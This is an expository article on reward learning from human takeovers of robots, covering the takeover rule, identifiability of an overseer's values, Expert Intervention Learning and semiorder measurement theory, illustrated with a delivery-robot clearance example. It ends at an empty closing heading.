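# What an overseer's takeovers reveal about their values

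## How a takeover records a judgment about value

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and other learning machines often choose their own actions while a person, the overseer, watches and can take control. Engineers call taking control a takeover, an intervention or a disengagement. Overseers take over mainly to prevent accidents, but each takeover is also evidence about what they want, because they step in when the machine's action looks enough worse than what they would have done.

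Researchers want such evidence because for many real tasks it is hard to define a numerical score that reliably rewards the right behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites this difficulty as the motive for reward learning, a family of methods that infer the score, or reward function, from data about people's choices. Takeovers require little extra effort to collect, since anyone who tests a robot under supervision collects them anyway. How much of a person's values they can recover depends first on what the record contains.

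### What the record holds

*LaND* (2020), by Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, describes an experiment that recorded takeovers about as simply as possible. A small ground robot steered itself along residential sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person switched off its autonomy when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, then put it back on the sidewalk and let it continue. Every half metre, the system stored the camera image, the steering command and whether autonomy was on or off. Over six hours and 17.4 km, it stored 34,800 entries, of which 1,926, or roughly one in eighteen, were disengagements.

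The other seventeen are also informative. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that a person who was free to step in and chose not to has judged the robot's actions good enough for the time being. Each moment of supervision therefore yields one bit, whether or not the person takes over.

Some systems store more information. Korkmaz and Bıyık also log what the overseer did after taking control, which is a small demonstration and carries information of its own. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) defines a log with four items per time step: the situation, the action, whether a takeover began, and the threshold at which the expert steps in. Nobody can directly observe a human overseer's threshold, but a test team can always record the situation, the machine's action and whether the person took over.

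### The takeover rule

Inferring the overseer's values from that bit requires an account of how they decide whether to take over. The usual account has a few parts.

The *action value*, V(s,a), is how good the overseer judges action a to be in situation s. The *reference action*, r, is the action they compare the machine's action with, usually the one they would have taken. Subtracting one value from the other gives the *value gap*, V(s,r) − V(s,a). Overseers do not step in at every small shortfall, so there is also a *tolerance*, t, which is the gap they accept before acting. The rule is then:

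take over when V(s,r) − V(s,a) > t.

The actions whose value gap exactly equals t form the *boundary*. The overseer leaves the machine alone on one side of the boundary and takes over on the other.

The notation in the technical papers clashes with the notation used here. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and reward, Q(s,a) stands for the value of an action and V(s) for the value of a situation. More precisely, Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and then following a given policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. When the reference action is the best one available, and value means expected total reward with the best choices from then on, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls the value gap the regret of a single step.

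### A robot on the pavement

Suppose a delivery robot passes pedestrians, and only the clearance d it leaves them, in metres, varies. The setting is fairly realistic. For *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021) walked a four-legged robot along 3.2 km of Atlanta sidewalks, among pedestrians, dogs and cyclists, with a few human interventions.

The overseer of the delivery robot would steer past at 1.5 m, perhaps because the pavement leaves no room for more. They value a clearance of d metres at exactly d, so V(s,d) = d, and one metre is worth one unit. That unit is the *value scale*. Their tolerance is 0.7. The value gap of a pass at clearance d is therefore 1.5 − d, and the overseer takes over when

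1.5 − d > 0.7, that is, when d < 0.8.

The boundary lies at 0.8 m. In this example, the robot passes one person at 0.9 m and is then on course to pass a second at 0.7 m.

| Clearance | Value gap | Compared with the tolerance | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 | below 0.7 | "0.9 m, no takeover" |
| 0.7 m | 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 | above 0.7 | "0.7 m, takeover" |

Only the last column exists outside the overseer's head. The log doesn't show the 1.5 m they would have chosen, the gap of 0.7 they would tolerate, or that they value each metre of clearance equally. It also doesn't show how close each decision was. A pass at 0.3 m would have had a gap of 1.2, 50% larger than the gap at 0.7 m, but its entry would still have been just a clearance and the word "takeover".

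### How far the rule is standard

Versions of this rule appear across the robotics literature. The closest is Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, in which the probability of a takeover is Φ(Q(s,a_h) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c). Here a_h is the action the human would take, E[Q(s,a′)] is the value the human expects the robot's action to have, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, converts the result into a probability. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a step instead of a curve. Its simulated expert intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95, when the value of the expert's own action exceeds that of the robot's by more than δ, and with the small remaining probability otherwise. Unlike the plain rule, both formulas allow for inconsistent judgment.

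The constants c and δ sit in the same place as t but are explained differently. For Korkmaz and Bıyık, c reflects the effort of taking over, so an overseer with a clumsy remote control will let more pass. Luo and colleagues treat δ as the expert's confidence level, with a smaller δ meaning more readiness to step in over slight faults. Instructions can also move the threshold. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had overseers block only catastrophic actions, and they note that a car may drive slowly while it learns but must not hit pedestrians. Tolerance as defined here combines effort, confidence and instructions, so the bit is the same whether a high t comes from leniency or from being far from the controls.

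Researchers differ somewhat on what the overseer compares. Saunders and colleagues slowed the game down so that the human could see each proposed action before it took effect. Korkmaz and Bıyık think this is unrealistic for robots. Their human decides before seeing the action, based on a guess about what the robot will do, so their formula has an expected value where the plain rule has V(s,a). An overseer who distrusts a robot could then take over just before a good action. Luo and colleagues separate the overseer's skill from their judgment, which the phrase "what they would have done" combines. Someone may see that a robot is handling a peg badly but be no better at inserting it. The reference action is then poor by the overseer's own standard, and the robot has to do even worse before the gap exceeds t.

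The rule is an idealisation. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports that real takeovers tend to follow a period of stalled progress rather than a single poor action. The rule is still the right place to begin, because if a perfectly consistent overseer who follows a known rule leaves parts of their values hidden, a less consistent one will not automatically reveal them.

### Three things to do with the record

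Researchers use takeover records for three purposes, and these need different amounts of information.

The least demanding approach is to predict takeovers. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a machine learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and block the actions that led to certain bad outcomes. They labeled each situation and action as blocked or not, and trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person. In Pong it prevented every bad outcome, even for learning agents other than the one it had trained on. In Road Runner, where the bad outcomes were more varied, it cut the rate of deaths by a factor of fifty without reaching zero. A Blocker for the delivery robot would need to learn one number, 0.8 m, but not why the overseer uses that threshold.

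The second purpose is to train a policy that avoids takeovers. Kahn and colleagues did this by planning. Their robot considered many possible sequences of steering commands, predicted the chance of disengagement along each, and carried out the first step of the best one. Luo and colleagues assigned a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the total. Other systems combine the takeover signal with the human's corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, Sirius, that treats takeovers both as corrective labels and as evidence of trust, and weights the robot's stored experience accordingly.

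A policy of this kind can be safe and useful without being the one the overseer would most like. Under the −1 and 0 labels, a robot that always passes at 0.85 m and one that always passes at 1.5 m both get perfect scores, although the overseer values the second 0.65 more on every pass. The guarantee that Luo and colleagues prove also allows for this gap. Their bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one includes a term proportional to δ, so the guarantee is weaker when the overseer is more tolerant.

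The third purpose is to recover the values themselves. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the machine does surprisingly worse than the person would have done, the person shows it what they wanted, and it tries to learn the part of their reward function that stays constant across tasks. Learning the values is useful because tasks change. If a parked van forces the delivery robot to pass either two people at 0.7 m or one person at 0.4 m, the overseer would take over in both cases, so even a perfect predictor of takeovers can't help the robot choose between them. To choose as the overseer would, the robot needs to know how much worse 0.4 m is than 0.7 m.

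### Too little data, or the wrong kind

There are two reasons why a record might fail to answer such a question, and more supervision cures only one of them.

From just the two entries above, an analyst who knows that the overseer takes over below some fixed clearance can tell only that the boundary lies between 0.7 m and 0.9 m. More data would narrow this range. A takeover at 0.78 m and a quiet pass at 0.82 m would shrink it from 20 cm to 4 cm, and enough passes close to 0.8 m would make it as small as anyone likes.

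A second overseer would also steer at 1.5 m but sees no benefit in clearance beyond 1 m. They assign a clearance of d metres a value of d up to 1 m and a value of 1 beyond that, and their tolerance is 0.2. The reference action has value 1, so they take over when 1 − d > 0.2, or d < 0.8, which is the same threshold as the first overseer's. The two overseers therefore act identically at every clearance. We can find the threshold from their takeovers, but no number of recorded passes would let us determine which of the two is holding the remote control.

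The technical word for this distinction is *identifiable*. A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of this old idea in economics, uses φ for everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal and θ for the thing one wants to know. Given a model, θ is identifiable if φ determines it. For a consistent overseer, φ is the takeover decision for each action in each situation, and θ might be the action values, the tolerance, or both. Lewbel stresses that the question of identifiability comes before estimation. If two values of θ imply the same φ, no estimation method can reliably converge on the true one as data accumulate.

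Knox and colleagues note that identifiability is a property of the model that generates the data, so a better learning algorithm does not help. They add that the unlimited data must be exhaustive. If the robot never came within 1 m of anyone, the overseer would never take over, and even an endless log would show only that the boundary is somewhere below 1 m.

Often the data rule out many candidate reward functions but leave several that are equally plausible given the feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this partial identifiability. Whether it does any harm depends on what the reward function is used for. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that use.

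The two overseers pass this test for the first two purposes, because they agree on which clearances lead to a takeover and hence on which policies avoid one, but they fail it for the third. Suppose the robot is about to pass someone at 1 m and could swing out to 1.5 m with a short delay. The detour gains 0.5 for the first overseer, which may well justify the delay, but with the second overseer the robot should keep going because the detour gains nothing.

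## What consistent takeovers leave undetermined when the reference action is fixed

Every overseer has infinitely many doubles, people with different values whose takeovers would be identical. The two overseers who both take over below 0.8 m are an ordinary example. A little algebra shows how much the doubles' values can differ.

The algebra is clearest if the analyst has every advantage. Assume that the overseer applies the takeover rule without error, and that the record is unlimited, so it contains their decision about every action in every situation. Assume also that the reference action in each situation never changes and, to begin with, that the tolerance is the same everywhere. Moving one term across the inequality turns the rule into:

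take over when V(s,a) < V(s,r) − t.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the machine does, so it acts as a threshold, the lowest value the overseer will allow. The analyst learns only which actions meet that threshold in each situation.

### Four changes that leave every takeover the same

Skalse and colleagues say that data determine a reward function "up to" a set of changes if those are exactly the changes that would leave the data the same. For takeovers, there are four kinds of change to consider. Call the delivery robot's first overseer A. A's pass mark is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8.

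The simplest change is to multiply V and t by the same positive number k. The rule becomes kV(s,r) − kV(s,a) > kt, and dividing both sides by k gives back the original. Overseer B values clearance at 10d and has a tolerance of 7, both ten times A's. B takes over when 15 − 10d > 7, which means when d < 0.8, just as A does.

Adding an amount c(s) that depends only on the situation makes no difference either, because it enters both halves of the value gap:

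[V(s,r) + c(s)] − [V(s,a) + c(s)] = V(s,r) − V(s,a).

If an overseer values a delivery in the rain far less than one in sunshine, no matter how the robot passes people, their takeovers will be the same as if they were indifferent to the weather. Takeovers therefore don't show which situations the overseer considers better.

These two changes resemble those in a result about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment. They consider this ambiguity superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Their constant has to be the same in every state because an agent that chooses where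 to go compares states with one another. An overseer deciding whether to take over compares only actions within one situation, so the added amount can vary freely between situations.

The third change adds the same amount h to the reference action's value and to the tolerance. For any other action the rule becomes V(s,r) + h − V(s,a) > t + h, and the two h's cancel. If the machine takes the reference action itself, the gap is 0, and the overseer doesn't take over as long as neither t nor t + h is negative. Switching to a reference action worth h more has the same effect as raising the value of the original one. Overseer C values clearance at d, as A does, but would pass at 2.0 m and tolerates a gap of 1.2. C's reference value and tolerance are both 0.5 higher than A's, and C takes over when 2.0 − d > 1.2, or d < 0.8.

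The last and most drastic change replaces V with any other function and t with any other non-negative tolerance, provided that actions that reached the old pass mark reach the new one and the rest still fall short. The takeovers stay the same because the rule depends only on which side of the mark an action lies. For example, overseer D values a clearance of d at −1/d, so each lost centimetre matters more the closer the robot already is. With a reference action of 1.5 m and a tolerance of 0.583, D's pass mark is −0.667 − 0.583 = −1.25, which is the value of a pass at exactly 0.8 m. Since −1/d rises with d, D also takes over below 0.8 m.

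Reshaping can go unnoticed even if it changes the order of the actions. An overseer who preferred 0.2 m to 0.7 m would be indistinguishable from A if both clearances fell short of the mark. Takeovers put actions into two groups and give no order within either, so in this respect they are less informative than comparisons, in which a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a person compares all possible stretches without error, a change to the rewards can go unnoticed only if it preserves their order and keeps zero at zero, apart from changes to moves that can't happen.

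### What the boundary does tell

The other three changes are special cases of the fourth. The fourth also covers every pair of overseers with identical takeovers, since by definition they have the same actions on each side of their pass marks. So we can identify only which actions an overseer accepts and which they refuse.

The division also puts no further restriction on V. For any division that leaves the reference action on the accepted side, we can give every accepted action the value 1, give every refused action the value 0, and set t = 0.5. Accepted actions then have a gap of 0 and pass, while refused actions have a gap of 1 and trigger a takeover. An overseer with only these two values would produce the whole record, however subtle the real person's values are.

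The boundary still provides information about values. Only accepted actions reach the pass mark, so the overseer must consider each of them better than any refused action in the same situation. The size of the gap is known only at the boundary, and even there only as one tolerance.

A single takeover also rules out any V under which all actions are equally good, because every gap would then be 0 and the overseer would never step in. Watching an optimal agent can never rule out the corresponding reward function, because, as Amin and Singh point out, a reward function that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal.

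How useful the boundary is depends on where it lies. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses the same value-gap rule and works out which policies avoid takeovers. Only one policy does if the overseer steps in at every departure from a single optimal action, but a great many do if the overseer objects to just one bad action in one situation. A machine can learn from the strict overseer's record what to do in every situation, but not how bad the alternatives are, so the record is of little help when the best action is unavailable.

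### What overseers A to D disagree about

| Overseer | Value of clearance d | Reference action | Tolerance | Gap at 0.7 m | Gap at 0.2 m | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d | 1.5 m | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| B | 10d | 1.5 m | 7 | 8 | 13 | 1.6 |
| C | d | 2.0 m | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| D | −1/d | 1.5 m | 0.583 | 0.76 | 4.33 | 5.7 |

The difference between A and B doesn't matter. B's numbers are larger, but the ratios are the same, so any choice that compares one gap with another comes out the same way. The ambiguity is only one of units, like dollars versus cents, and fixing a unit by convention removes it.

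Between A and C there is a difference of character. C has higher standards and is more lenient about them. An engineer who wanted to know whether this overseer was easy-going would get no answer from the log, because a demanding person who lets a lot pass and a modest person who lets little pass draw the same line. (A new reference action, such as a wall might force on both of them, would separate the two if their tolerances held still.)

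D disagrees with A about harm. Measured by the value gap, a pass at 0.2 m is 1.6 times as bad as a pass at 0.7 m for A, and 5.7 times as bad for D. Such ratios decide cases like that of the parked van, where the robot must pass either two people at 0.7 m or one person at 0.4 m. Suppose the value gaps add up. For A, the two passes at 0.7 m total 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the single pass at 0.4 m comes to 1.1, so the robot should pass the one person. For D, the two passes total 1.52 and the single pass comes to 1.83, so the robot should pass the two people, even though the two overseers' takeovers are identical.

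### When the tolerance varies by situation

So far we have assumed that the tolerance is the same in every situation, which lets us compare how bad actions are across situations, relative to the reference action. Suppose the overseer takes over when the robot passes within 0.8 m of an adult or 1.2 m of a child, and the reference action is to pass at 1.5 m in both cases. If the tolerance is constant, the overseer considers 1.2 m from a child exactly as much worse than the reference action as 0.8 m from an adult. Such equalities can link every situation in which the overseer has a boundary.

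The chain breaks if the tolerance can vary between situations. Suppose one overseer values clearance at d for adults and children alike, but keeps a thumb on the button near children and tolerates a gap of only 0.3 there. Another has a tolerance of 0.7 everywhere and values clearance from children at 7d/3. The first takes over near a child when 1.5 − d > 0.3, and the second when 7(1.5 − d)/3 > 0.7. Both conditions reduce to d < 1.2, so their takeovers are identical, even though the second cares more about children's space and the first is only quicker to act around children. In terms of the four changes, the multiplier k and the amount h can now take a different value in each situation.

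Real overseers' tolerances very likely vary between situations. Pronovost and colleagues remark that a human can be quick to intervene in safety-critical situations and much more relaxed elsewhere. We can then compare actions only within a situation, where accepted actions still rank above refused ones. Even that comparison would be unreliable if the tolerance also depended on the action, because an overseer who can't react in time to a sudden swerve will let it pass, however much they dislike it.

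### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), a robotics conference paper, presented a method for learning the boundary called Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL. A longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), updated the proofs and added an experiment with an inconsistent expert and a counterexample to a rival method.

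In their model, the expert considers some combinations of situation and action "good enough". While the robot stays among these, the expert leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves, they take over and steer it back. The robot learns a cost function Q(s,a), in which lower is better, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. The letter Q is a little misleading here. There is no reward in this set-up and Q doesn't predict a total of anything, so it is purely a score that the method bends into shape with three constraints:

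- Q(s,a) ≤ B for actions the expert let pass;
- Q(s,a) > B for bad actions, which are those in a short window before a takeover;
- Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for an action a that the expert took after seizing control, compared with every other action a′ available at that moment.

The first two constraints encode the takeover bit, with B as the threshold. The encoding isn't quite literal, because the window before a takeover includes actions that the expert had not yet stopped. The third constraint adds information from the expert's own driving.

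To fit Q, Spencer and colleagues turn each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation. An action the expert let pass contributes max(0, Q(s,a) − B), and a bad action contributes max(0, B − Q(s,a)). An action the expert took contributes the sum of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) over the alternatives a′. The loss is the first two kinds of penalty plus λ times the third, where λ sets how much the expert's driving counts. After each drive, they add the new data to the old and refit Q to all of it.

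They prove that, over many rounds, at least one of the learned cost functions does almost as well, in the situations it brings about, as the best single cost function in hindsight. The guarantee also holds with the first two constraints alone, so an emergency stop button is enough. But the guarantee is a bound on the loss, which measures how well Q sorts actions and gives little information about how well Q matches the expert's values.

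Spencer and colleagues set the threshold B to 0 and write that "the precise value of B is irrelevant" because it only offsets the cost function. The 2020 paper adds that the choice "absorbs into the bias", meaning the constant term in the score. The four changes show why this is safe. Adding the same number to every cost and to B leaves all three constraints as they were, so B can be anything. With B = 0, a cost function that fits overseer A is the value gap minus the tolerance, (1.5 − d) − 0.7 = 0.8 − d. One that fits D is 1/d − 1.25. Both are zero or less exactly when d is at least 0.8, and someone given only the first formula could not recover the reference value of 1.5 and the tolerance of 0.7 from its 0.8. The unit of cost is also arbitrary, since multiplying all the costs by a positive number breaks none of the constraints.

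The penalties allow one solution that the constraints exclude. If B = 0 and Q is zero for every action, all the penalties are zero, even though Q should exceed B for bad actions. Requiring Q to exceed B by some margin, such as 1, for bad actions would rule out this solution. The margin would also set the unit of cost by convention.

Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to learn less than the whole of the expert's values. They argue that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere would require querying the expert everywhere, whereas learning one that is good enough requires only a level set of the value function. A level set is a set of points with the same value, like a contour line on a map, and the one they want is the boundary. They present this as a way to learn faster, but it is also the most that anyone could learn from the takeover bit without further assumptions. The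 third constraint can add information if the expert's steering after a takeover shows what they would have done all along. In that case, it separates A, who steers to 1.5 m, from C, who steers to 2.0 m, but it doesn't separate A from B or D.

### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and in reality. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, scoring each by a weighted sum of a few features: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and how far it would be from the nearest obstacle and from the planned path. They trained the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, starting from deliberately bad weights and one example drive. They compared the method with behavioural cloning, which imitates recordings of the expert's driving; DAgger, which has the expert label every situation the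 robot gets into; and HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the expert does after taking over.

In simulation, the expert was a hand-tuned cost function of the same form as the learner's, with its own threshold B_E. It took over whenever the cost of the car's action exceeded B_E. This differs from the value-gap rule because the simulated expert would step in at a high-cost action even if no better one were available. It is equivalent to an overseer whose tolerance in each situation is B_E minus the cost of the best action there. Spencer and colleagues measured success by the average value gap on the expert's own scale. EIL had the smallest gap for a given amount of data, whether they counted all samples or only the expert's. HG-DAgger is EIL without the first two constraints, so they credit the improvement largely to the takeover bit. However, the learner used exactly the same features as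 the expert, an advantage it would not have with a human overseer.

The expert's B_E matters, even though the learner's B may not. When Spencer and colleagues varied B_E from −1 to 1, the best results after 200 steps came from the middle of the range. An expert who stepped in too readily spent more effort and kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from. An expert who rarely stepped in gave the car neither corrections nor demonstrations.

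With the real car, a human supervised, under instructions to intervene as consistently as possible on the basis of collisions and jerky steering. For the right turn, the results were:

| Driver | Expert samples until collision-free | All samples until collision-free | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | never within 1,680 | never within 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
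| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many samples as EIL, but it weaved, because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. EIL drove almost as smoothly as the human. The more informative result is that EIL kept only 0.396 m from obstacles on average, while the human kept 0.675 m. This is about what one would expect from a car that had learned what the human would tolerate. However, HG-DAgger also drove much closer than the human, so the takeover bit can't be the whole explanation.

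The counterexample to HG-DAgger shows what the takeover bit adds. At a fork, going left leads to a place where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out, while going right avoids that place. A learner that keeps only the demonstrations can go left on every run and copy the way out perfectly, so it has zero loss but always triggers a takeover. EIL's second constraint penalises the left turn.

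Spencer and colleagues switched to a video game, CarRacing, to test an inconsistent expert. The car steered left, right or straight based on the screen image. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its scores determined both how it drove and when it intervened. These scores often differed widely between similar-looking scenes, so the expert treated some bad situations as good enough and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger again needed the least data at first, but both then stopped improving. Their final performance depended heavily on the initial weights, because no single cost function fitted the expert's decisions best. Spencer and colleagues take this as a good indication of how a novice supervisor might affect the method.

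The comparison with a novice is only approximate. A trained network gives the same image the same score every time, so this expert was perfectly consistent in the sense assumed here, but its tolerance in effect varied erratically from scene to scene. A novice's tolerance would probably vary too, but a novice would also make different decisions about the same scene on different days.

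## What more can be learned when the reference action varies

Suppose the delivery robot turns into a corridor where the walls leave at most 1.0 m between it and a pedestrian. All four overseers would prefer more room, so 1.0 m is now the reference action for each. Assume that each overseer values a given clearance as much in the corridor as on the pavement and has the same tolerance in both places.

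A now takes over when 1.0 − d > 0.7, that is, when d < 0.3. B takes over when 10 − 10d > 7, which again gives d < 0.3. D takes over when −1 + 1/d > 0.583, or d < 0.63. C tolerates a gap of 1.2, and the gap in the corridor is only 1.0 even when the robot touches someone, so C never takes over.

On the pavement, C's more demanding reference action offset C's higher tolerance. In the corridor, A and C have the same reference action, so the difference in tolerance shows. D looked like A because both consider a pass at 0.8 m exactly one tolerance worse than a pass at 1.5 m, but their losses grow differently as the pass gets closer. Going from 1.0 m to 0.63 m is a loss of a whole tolerance for D but only 0.37, about half a tolerance, for A.

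We cannot distinguish A from B in any corridor, because B's value gap and tolerance are both ten times A's whatever the reference action. We also cannot detect value that depends only on the situation, because the overseer still compares actions within a single situation.

### Counting in tolerances

Each passage adds one boundary, so a series of passages can build a scale. On the pavement, A's boundary shows that 0.8 m is one tolerance worse than 1.5 m. If the robot then enters a passage where 0.8 m is the best it can do, the new boundary is one tolerance worse than 0.8 m, and therefore two tolerances worse than 1.5 m. The analyst can repeat this, using each boundary as the next reference action, until the overseer no longer takes over.

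| Reference action | A and B take over below | C takes over below | D takes over below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choice on the pavement | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.3 m | never | 0.63 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.1 m | never | 0.55 m |
| 0.55 m | never | never | 0.41 m |

Starting from 1.5 m, A's steps end at 0.8 m and 0.1 m, where the chain stops because the last 0.1 m is worth less than a tolerance. These steps are equally long, so for A, value rises in proportion to clearance. D's steps end at 0.8, 0.55 and 0.41 m. They get shorter, so for D, each centimetre matters more the closer the robot is.

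Steps in equal ratios would suggest that the overseer's values follow the logarithm of clearance. For example, if the boundary always lay at 53% of the reference action's clearance, the steps would be at 0.8 m and 0.43 m. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes a similar pattern in perception. Under Weber's law, the smallest change in a stimulus that people notice is proportional to the stimulus.

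A scale in tolerances can settle some choices even if the analyst doesn't know the exact value that A gives to each clearance. For example, the parked van forces the robot to pass either two people at 0.7 m or one person at 0.4 m. With 1.5 m as the reference action, A takes over at 0.7 m, so each pass at that distance is worse than the reference by more than one tolerance. If we assume again that value gaps add up, the two passes together are worse by more than two tolerances. The single pass at 0.4 m is worse by less than two, because A's second step doesn't come until 0.1 m. The robot should therefore pass the one person.

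### Semiorders

Economists and psychologists developed the theory of such scales for preferences, where the threshold comes from the limits of perception. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) includes his example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste the difference when one grain is added to a cup, however many grains it already holds. Under the usual assumption, people would therefore not care how much sugar was in their coffee, but most people do.

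Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. Option x beats option y only if its utility, meaning how good it is for the person, is higher by more than a threshold δ:

x beats y when u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Replacing u with V, δ with t and x with the reference action turns this into the takeover rule. If the reference action never changes, the takeovers show only how other actions compare with it. Passages of different widths provide the other comparisons.

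In Luce's version the threshold could depend on the level of utility. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, proved that for a finite set of options it can always be constant. They simplified Luce's axioms to three conditions, and showed that any comparisons that meet them fit some assignment of numbers in which x beats y exactly when x's number is more than 1 higher. For takeovers, let "x beats y" mean that the overseer takes over from y when x is the reference action. The conditions are then:

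- No action beats itself.
- If x beats y and z beats w, then x beats w or z beats y.
- If z beats x and x beats y, then for any action w, z beats w or w beats y.

The last condition says that if z and y are two steps apart, no action can be within one step of both.

An analyst can use these conditions to detect an overseer whose tolerance is not constant. Suppose that with 1.5 m as the reference action, an overseer takes over when the robot keeps 0.75 m but not when it keeps 0.9 m. In narrower passages, the same overseer takes over at 0.55 m if the robot could have kept 0.75 m, but not if it could have kept 0.9 m. Then 1.5 m beats 0.75 m and 0.75 m beats 0.55 m, but 1.5 m doesn't beat 0.9 m and 0.9 m doesn't beat 0.55 m. No set of values with a single tolerance can produce this pattern.

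A tolerance that depends on the reference action can produce them, because it guarantees only the first two conditions. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, call a relation that meets those two an interval order. Any record with a single reference action fits some set of values with a constant tolerance, so such a record could not have ruled out a constant tolerance.

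### How far the scale is unique

In their handbook chapter *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) divide measurement into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers to things, and the second is to say how far that assignment is unique. Scott and Suppes's theorem deals with the first problem. Argenziano and Gilboa address the second, arguing that thresholds make utility "almost unique".

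Argenziano and Gilboa argue that real choices show which differences are too small to matter to a person, as well as which options the person prefers. They use this to argue against the textbook view in economics that utility is only ordinal. On that view, choices don't show how much a person prefers one option to another, so any function that preserves the order is as good as any other. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person reliably notices. The number of these steps between two options is the same in every utility function that fits the choices with a given threshold. If x is between four and five steps above y, and y is between one and two steps above z, then the person's preference for x over y is stronger than their preference for y over z.

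They use money as an illustration. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents will buy, but someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice another dollar. There are probably more noticeable steps between nothing and $100 than between $100 and $200, which gives an observable meaning to the claim that extra money is worth less to the rich. D's shortening steps give a similar meaning to the claim that clearance matters more at close range.

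The word "almost" allows for what happens inside a step. Under some conditions on how rich the set of options is, two functions u and v fit the same choices with the same threshold if v = f(u), where f is increasing and

f(a + δ) = f(a) + δ for every a.

So f can have any increasing shape over one interval of length δ, provided that it rises by δ, but it must repeat that shape over all the other intervals of that length.

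Suppose an overseer E has A's tolerance of 0.7 but values clearance unevenly. For E, going from 0.8 m to 1.15 m adds 0.6, and going from there to 1.5 m adds only 0.1. Likewise, going from 0.1 m to 0.45 m adds 0.6, and going from there to 0.8 m adds 0.1. Any 0.7 m stretch is therefore worth 0.7, so E's boundary, like A's, is always 0.7 m below the reference action, and takeovers cannot distinguish E from A in a passage of any width. However, if the robot could widen a pass from 1.15 m to 1.5 m by making a short detour, the gain would be half of A's tolerance but a seventh of E's.

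Because of this freedom, we can't tell whether two passes of the parked van at 0.7 m are worse for D than one pass at 0.4 m. D loses between one and two tolerances from each pass at 0.7 m, so between two and four from two passes, and between three and four from one pass at 0.4 m. Even unlimited takeovers at every possible width would not settle which is worse.

Finite data leave more uncertainty about A's values. Suppose the robot only passes at 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 or 1.5 m, and each of these is sometimes the best available. A tolerates the next clearance down from the reference action and takes over from anything lower. The total gap in value between 1.5 m and 0.3 m could then be anything from just over one tolerance to three. If every clearance were available, the range would shrink to between one and two tolerances.

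Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, work out how much such scales can vary. They sort the options into consecutive classes, each containing options that don't beat one another. An option k classes above the starting class is then more than k − 1 thresholds, and at most 2k + 1, above any option in the starting class. In one of their examples, the options are the whole numbers, and each number beats all those at least two below it. The gap between 0 and 10 can then be ten thresholds or just over five.

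Measurement error also builds up along a chain. If the analyst has located A's first step between 0.78 m and 0.82 m, a 4 cm range, the second step starts from an uncertain point. Even if the analyst located the next boundary equally well, the range for the second step would be about 8 cm.

Bouyssou and Pirlot also note that a constant threshold allows only finitely many steps between two options. D's steps get shorter and shorter but never reach zero clearance, so touching a pedestrian can't have a finite value on D's scale. For A, however, contact is less than three tolerances worse than a pass at 1.5 m.

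### What the argument needs from an overseer

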